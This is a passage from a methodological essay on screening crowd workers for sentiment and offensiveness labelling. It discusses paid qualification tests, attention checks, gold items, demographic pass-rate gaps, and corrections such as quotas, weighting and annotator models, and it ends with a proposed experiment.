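| Fewer than 100 | 35.0% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 16.4% |
| More than 5,000 | 11.3% |

The people who remain were able and willing to spend months on poorly paid tasks. They may differ from other workers in income, free time or age, but Hara and colleagues' logs contain no demographic data to test this. Approval-rate filters can be much less restrictive. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) reports that more than 95 per cent of workers on Prolific meet a 98 per cent threshold.

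An unpaid test can change the pool of workers by discouraging some people from taking it. Suppose a ten-minute task pays $2.06, as in the video study, but workers must first take a five-minute unpaid test. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of passing can expect to earn about $7.90 an hour overall, and someone with a 50 per cent chance about $6.20. People who suspect that their readings differ from the answer key therefore have less reason to start. The effect would be weaker for a longer job, because the test would take up a smaller share of a successful worker's time.

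### A short paid test open to everyone

Kummerfeld prefers that requesters offer a short paid task with few or no entry requirements, then invite the people who did well to do the main job. Ashida and Sugawara (2022) followed his advice in *Possible Stories* when they hired people to write story endings and questions. Their qualification task was a short version of part of the real one, and any worker on Mechanical Turk could take it. They set pay for the main tasks at $12 an hour or more.

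Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, paid people $2.50 to take a five-question qualifying test for a reading-comprehension job. Passing required three correct answers, and 60 per cent of the 200 people who took the test passed, so each qualified worker cost a little over $4 before platform fees. But only people with 1,000 approved tasks and a 98 per cent approval rate could take the test, so workers still had to do low-paid work first. Without this filter, the pass rate might be lower. If only one person in five passed, each qualified worker would cost $12.50.

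Payment also has to cover people who fail the screening test. *CrossNews-UA* paid $0.20 for each exam answer that the requesters accepted, which left workers at risk of going unpaid for rejected answers. Paying for every honest attempt removes that risk, but it also attracts people who click through for the money, so the requester still needs an attention check.

Kummerfeld acknowledges that a paid test can still produce a biased sample, especially for subjective tasks. He suggests weighting the remaining annotators' answers if there are enough of them. A paid test also makes the problem easier to study. If the requester asks about age, gender and language, and keeps the answers of people who fail, anyone can check whether some groups failed more often than others.

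## Does screening reduce systematic bias?

The screening experiments described earlier mostly measured accuracy or agreement, not bias. A direct test would compare two demographic groups' labels with and without screening, and check both sets against what the target population says. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) came close to this, but it looked at workers' opinions, not their demographics.

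### Stricter entry rules and workers' opinions

Draws and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk workers to read search results on debated questions, such as whether zoos should exist. The workers rated each page on a seven-point scale from "strongly opposing" to "strongly supporting" and gave their own position on the question. The task resembles sentiment labelling because the workers were judging the attitude in someone else's text. After a first round with poor agreement, the researchers tightened the entry rules and ran a second.

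| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rules | Approval rate of 95% or more | Approval rate above 98%, plus Masters status |
| Countries | United States | Other countries where most people speak English as well |
| Material | 643 search results on 2 questions | 480 search results on 9 questions, all with a clear stance |
| Workers | 109 | 56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.79 |
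| Correlation between a worker's own position and average rating | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Correlation between a worker's first rating and the average of the rest | 0.31 | 0.04 |

In the first round, workers who favoured something tended to rate the pages as more favourable to it. This tendency disappeared in the second round, but the entry rules may have contributed little to the change. Draws and colleagues had also removed every ambiguous search result, because they suspected these were the main source of the bias. A reader's opinion of zoos can have little effect on how they rate a page that openly defends them. With only 56 workers, the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.2, so opinion may still have had some influence.

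Careless answering could also have produced the first-round correlations. Someone who clicks near the top of every scale will report liking zoos and rate every page as favourable to them. The same habit would make a worker's first rating predict the rest, which the researchers interpreted as anchoring, the tendency to judge later items by the first one. The attention checks required workers to pick a particular option, so they would have caught the most careless people but not those who skimmed. The study cannot show whether skimming or workers' opinions caused the correlations. If skimming did, the stricter rules may well have removed a systematic error. If opinions did, the change of material is the likelier explanation.

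### Group differences that survive the filters

Two studies found demographic differences among annotators who had already passed some screening. Ding and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers with approval rates above 97 per cent, but ratings of the video clips still rose with annotators' age. Pei and Jurgens used MACE, a statistical model that estimates an annotator's competence from how well their labels fit with everyone else's, and dropped one of eight pilot annotators for scoring below 0.1. Schäfer and colleagues write that Pei and Jurgens also removed annotators with very low competence scores from their dataset, POPQUORN. Black and White annotators' offensiveness ratings still differed by 0.29 points.

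These filters therefore do not eliminate group differences. They may have reduced those differences, but neither study compares its results with ratings from people the filters excluded.

Even comparing the gap between groups before and after screening could mislead, because the gap can widen when screening removes bias. Suppose half the target population would rate a sentence +0.9 and the other half +0.7, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the pool has the same mix. If a tenth of each group clicks at random, the group averages drop to +0.81 and +0.63, a gap of 0.18, and the pool's average is +0.72, which is 0.08 too low. A test that removes the random clickers corrects the pool's average to +0.80 but widens the gap to 0.20.

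### Reminders and guesses about other people

In their workshop paper *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2018), Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed measuring bias by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with the labels they give. In a 2019 experiment, they asked workers to label statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated, and workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it. Something similar could happen with sentiment labels. A worker who agrees that a tax is "theft" may read the claim as a plain statement of fact and label it "neutral".

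*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James et al., 2023) summarises the 2019 findings that workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, even when they were experienced. This suggests that platform filters, which select for experience, may not remove this bias.

Hube and colleagues tried changing the task instead of the workers. In one version, they reminded workers that the topic was controversial and asked them to watch for the influence of their own views. In another, they asked workers to label each statement as they thought most other workers would. This made the labels more consistent, but it reduces bias only if workers correctly judge what others think.

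Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tested whether asking people to guess others' answers reduces annotator bias. They recruited 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans on Prolific and chose short political statements that had divided the parties in a pilot study. Participants rated from 0 to 1 how far a statement counted as an argument, whether or not they agreed with it, and then guessed what others had answered. In the larger of two experiments, 1,260 people guessed the average answer of a group that was half Democrats and half Republicans.

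Guessing almost closed the gap between the parties' median answers. It fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for statements with a Democratic message and from 0.14 to 0.01 for those with a Republican one. The mean answers show whether the guesses were right.

| Message of the statements | Democrats' own rating | Republicans' own rating | Average of both parties | Democrats' guess | Republicans' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
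| Democratic | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Republican | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For the Republican statements, both parties' guesses came within 0.02 of the true average, much closer than either party's own ratings. For the Democratic statements, both parties guessed too low, by 0.08 and 0.11. Participants in the second experiment overestimated how firmly Republicans would reject these statements, which may explain the low guesses. A requester who hired only Democrats and asked for their own ratings would have missed the average by just 0.05. For these statements, guessing brought the parties' answers closer together but further from the true average. VADER's annotators also had to guess what most people would say, so its word scores could contain similar errors.

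Guesses still have an advantage when few people label each text, because they vary much less from person to person. Jakobsen and colleagues calculate that guesses are closer to the population's average than people's own ratings are when each statement has fewer than 19 annotators. If all the annotators come from one party, the advantage lasts up to about 40 annotators. Paying for accurate guesses made no noteworthy difference. The main limitation is that the requester must already know which groups disagree in order to tell annotators whose answers to guess.

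### Who fails the tests

Some groups can pass attention checks more often than others, even though the questions have obvious right answers. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, recommend these questions, which survey researchers call screeners, to find people who are not reading a survey properly. But their 2014 study found that passing was related to politically relevant characteristics. Dropping everyone who fails therefore leaves a sample that represents a somewhat different population from the one the researchers meant to study.

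Reading tests probably have a larger effect than attention checks, because they measure skill as well as care. In POPQUORN's question-answering task, which was scored from 0 to 1, people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25, and women scored 0.03 lower than men. These gaps are in addition to the ones by education and ethnicity described earlier.

As with gold items, modest gaps in scores can become large gaps in pass rates. If passing takes seven correct answers out of ten, someone with a 75 per cent chance on each question passes 78 per cent of the time, and someone with a 66 per cent chance passes only 54 per cent of the time. White and Hispanic annotators' scores in the POPQUORN task also differed by about nine percentage points. If the lower-scoring group made up 20 per cent of the pool before such a test, it would make up 15 per cent of those who passed.

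A reading test can also reduce a skew by accident. Ding and colleagues' first batch of annotators was mostly young, and the people who did best on the POPQUORN task were in their forties and fifties. Suppose the younger people in such a pool had a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly and the older ones 80 per cent. The same pass mark would raise the older group's share from 15 to 19 per cent. If the older group were 25 years older on average, the pool's average age would rise by about a year and its average rating by 0.005 points. The pool's ratings were about 0.09 points too low to begin with, so this would correct only a small part of the error.

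Answer keys to reading tests also contain mistakes. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 questions on which the workers' answers did not fully match the key, and found eight where the key was wrong and the workers were right. A requester who uses published questions as a test should check the answers first.

### Misreading and honest disagreement

The case for screening is strongest when carelessness is more common in one group than in another. Suppose two groups are the same size, and all their attentive members would rate a sentence +0.8. If 5 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second click at random, and random clicks average 0, the groups' averages are +0.76 and +0.64. A researcher would report a group difference of 0.12 caused entirely by inattention, and the pool's average of +0.70 would be 0.10 too low. Removing the random clickers corrects both errors. It leaves fewer members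 of the second group in the pool, but this doesn't distort the average because attentive people in both groups agree.

Poor knowledge of the language could have the same effect as carelessness. But labels alone don't show whether an annotator missed an insult or tolerated it, so a fluency requirement may remove either errors or legitimate views. Whether the requester sets one visibly affects the dataset. In Liu and colleagues' data, native speakers of English labelled 23.2 per cent of a set of Wikipedia comments aggressive, and non-native speakers 16.1 per cent. If each group supplied half the labels, about 19.7 per cent would be "aggressive".

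A follow-up question can help distinguish misreading from disagreement. The requester could offer several paraphrases of a sentence and ask which one matches the writer's meaning. An annotator who thinks "can't complain" means the writer is unhappy has misunderstood it. One who picks the right paraphrase but still rates the sentence slightly negative, because it sounds grudging, has understood it and reacted differently.

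Gold items are more likely to exclude people for their views. Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets for hate speech against women, and compared their answers with expert labels. Two of the researchers produced the expert labels, and a third, a specialist in anti-discrimination law, settled their disagreements. Workers' agreement with these labels was related to their politics, sexist attitudes, personality and moral identity. A gold test built from the same labels would therefore select workers partly by their politics and attitudes.

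This selection is a problem for descriptive labels, which record people's own views, but not for prescriptive ones, which apply a written policy. Hettiachchi and colleagues caution that their expert labels are not equivalent to ground truth. In sentiment labelling, the risk is probably greatest with political texts.

A requester who keeps the labels from workers who failed the screening test can check whether they were clicking at random. Random clickers agree about as often as chance predicts, so their Krippendorff's alpha is close to zero. If the workers who failed agree with one another almost as well as those who passed, most of them probably read the texts. The requester still cannot tell whether they understood the texts correctly, because people with the same gap in their English also agree.

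### Changing the mix of annotators directly

Screening can only change the mix of groups as a side effect. Quotas, weighting and models that account for individual annotators address it directly.

A quota reserves a fixed number of places for each group. The requester needs to know the mix of groups in the target population, and each person's group before they start work. Jakobsen and colleagues used Prolific's records to recruit Democrats and Republicans separately, then asked participants for their party again. They excluded 102 people, about 6 per cent of the total, whose two answers did not match. Quotas barely reduce precision, because every rating counts equally. Their drawbacks are slow recruitment and incomplete coverage. Ding and colleagues found that the rounds for under-represented groups filled slowly and only partly.

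A balanced pool does not give every text a balanced set of annotators. With two groups of equal size and three annotators chosen at random, all three come from the same group for a quarter of the texts. These imbalances favor each group equally often and cancel out over a large dataset, so they add random error to individual labels but no systematic bias.

Weighting works after the labels are in. It requires the group of the person behind each label, as well as the population's mix, and it reduces precision because it relies heavily on a few people. If ratings vary equally within each group, $n$ weighted ratings are only as precise as

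$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_g q_g^2 / p_g}$$

unweighted ones, where $q_g$ is again a group's share of the population and $p_g$ its share of the pool. For a population split evenly between two groups, 100 ratings from a pool that is 80 per cent group A count as 64. From a pool that is 95 per cent A, they count as 19.

For single texts, this drawback of weighting often outweighs the benefit. In the earlier example, with a bias of 0.12 and a variance of 0.36, weighting reduces the typical error only if each text has at least 15 annotators. With a bias of 0.09 points and a standard deviation of one point, which is closer to the figures for the video clips, each text needs about 70. Weighting is more likely to help with the average of a whole dataset, because that average may rest on thousands of ratings.

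Weighting also can't correct a text that nobody from the under-represented group rated. If group B makes up 20 per cent of the pool and each text has three annotators, about half of the texts have no rating from B. Population-Aligned Instance Replication, a method that Eckman and colleagues tested in simulations, works on the whole training set instead. It repeats the labels of under-represented annotators wherever they occur, so that the training data has the right overall mix. But the copies add no new information, so if only five people from group B took part, the model learns those five people's habits along with whatever the group has in common.

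Other methods build the annotators into a statistical model. Liu and colleagues' model, GroupAnno, handles yes-or-no labels such as "toxic". For each annotator $r$, it estimates how likely she is to say "yes" when the true answer is yes, and how likely she is to say "no" when it is no. The expected value of each probability is a sum:

$$\mu_r = u + \sum_k \pi_{k,g} + \pi_r$$

Here $u$ is the average over all annotators, $\pi_{k,g}$ is the shift for an annotator's group on characteristic $k$ (gender, age, education or language), and $\pi_r$ is the annotator's personal shift. The program starts with the majority's answers as its initial estimate of the correct answers. It uses them to calculate the shifts, uses the shifts to refine the estimate, and repeats. The group terms are meant to help most with annotators who have labelled only a few texts.

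GroupAnno assumes that every text has one true label, which suits tasks with written criteria. When groups sincerely disagree, this assumption puts the smaller group at a disadvantage. If 80 per cent of annotators come from group A and the rest from group B, the model's initial estimate of the true labels will mostly reflect group A's view, and the model is then likely to correct group B's labels as errors.

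A model with a separate output for each annotator, like the one in *Dealing with Disagreements*, does not need a single correct label for each text. It can predict how every annotator would have labelled every text, including texts that nobody from group B rated. The requester can then average these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population. This requires many labels from each annotator, linked by an anonymous ID, and each annotator's group. The predictions are less reliable than real labels, particularly for annotators who labelled few texts.

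Like weighting, quotas and annotator models cannot undo selection within a group. If the only members of group B who pass the screening test are those who think like group A, a quota will fill B's places with those people.

### An experiment to settle the question

A researcher could measure the effect of screening on bias by testing all the workers and excluding none. A survey organisation would collect ratings of about 200 texts, some plain and some with sarcasm or faint praise, from 1,000 people drawn at random from the target population. Their average ratings would serve as the standard. Another 1,000 people, hired on a crowdwork platform with almost no entry requirements, would each rate 40 of the same texts. They would also take an attention check, a reading test and a test with gold items, and would receive full pay whether or not they passed. Questions about age, gender, ethnicity,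 language and politics would come at the end, so nobody would have a reason to lie to qualify.

For each test, the researcher then calculates the crowd's average rating with everyone included and again with only those who passed. The useful results are each group's pass rate, the gap between groups and, most importantly, whether the average moved towards or away from the random sample's.

Using the same people for both calculations makes the comparison much more precise. If a share $r$ of the $N$ workers pass, and workers' average ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the shift is

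$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{rN}}$$

With 1,000 workers, a pass rate of 75 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, this standard error is about 0.009 points. It would be about 0.022 with two separate pools of 1,000, one screened and one not, because the pools would also differ by chance. The crowd's distance from the random sample also has a standard error of 0.022. The experiment could therefore show whether the crowd was above or below the target if the bias were 0.09 points, but not if it were 0.02.

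This part of the experiment measures only selection. Real tests also teach workers the expected answers and discourage some from applying, so another randomly chosen group should face the tests in their usual form. These workers would learn in advance that only those who pass get the main job, and would see the correct answers afterwards. Any further change in the labels or the mix of workers would come from training or discouragement.

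The gold items should come in two versions. Experts would write the answer key for one, and the other would contain only texts on which at least nine in ten people in every large group of the random sample agree. If screening with the experts' version moves the average away from the random sample's and screening with the other version does not, the experts' answer key is causing the shift, and requesters could keep testing workers with better items.

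Some participants would copy their answers from a language model, so the researcher should give several current models the whole task and look for workers whose ratings match one model's unusually closely. Paying the workers is a modest part of the cost. At $12 an hour, 20-minute sessions with 1,000 workers cost $4,000 before platform fees. Recruiting a random sample would cost far more.

For some of the texts, everyone would also choose the paraphrase that best matches the writer's meaning. The most informative participants would be those who fail the experts' gold test but choose the correct paraphrases. If adding their ratings back brings the crowd's ratings closer to the random sample's, the test has been excluding people whose readings the requester needed.
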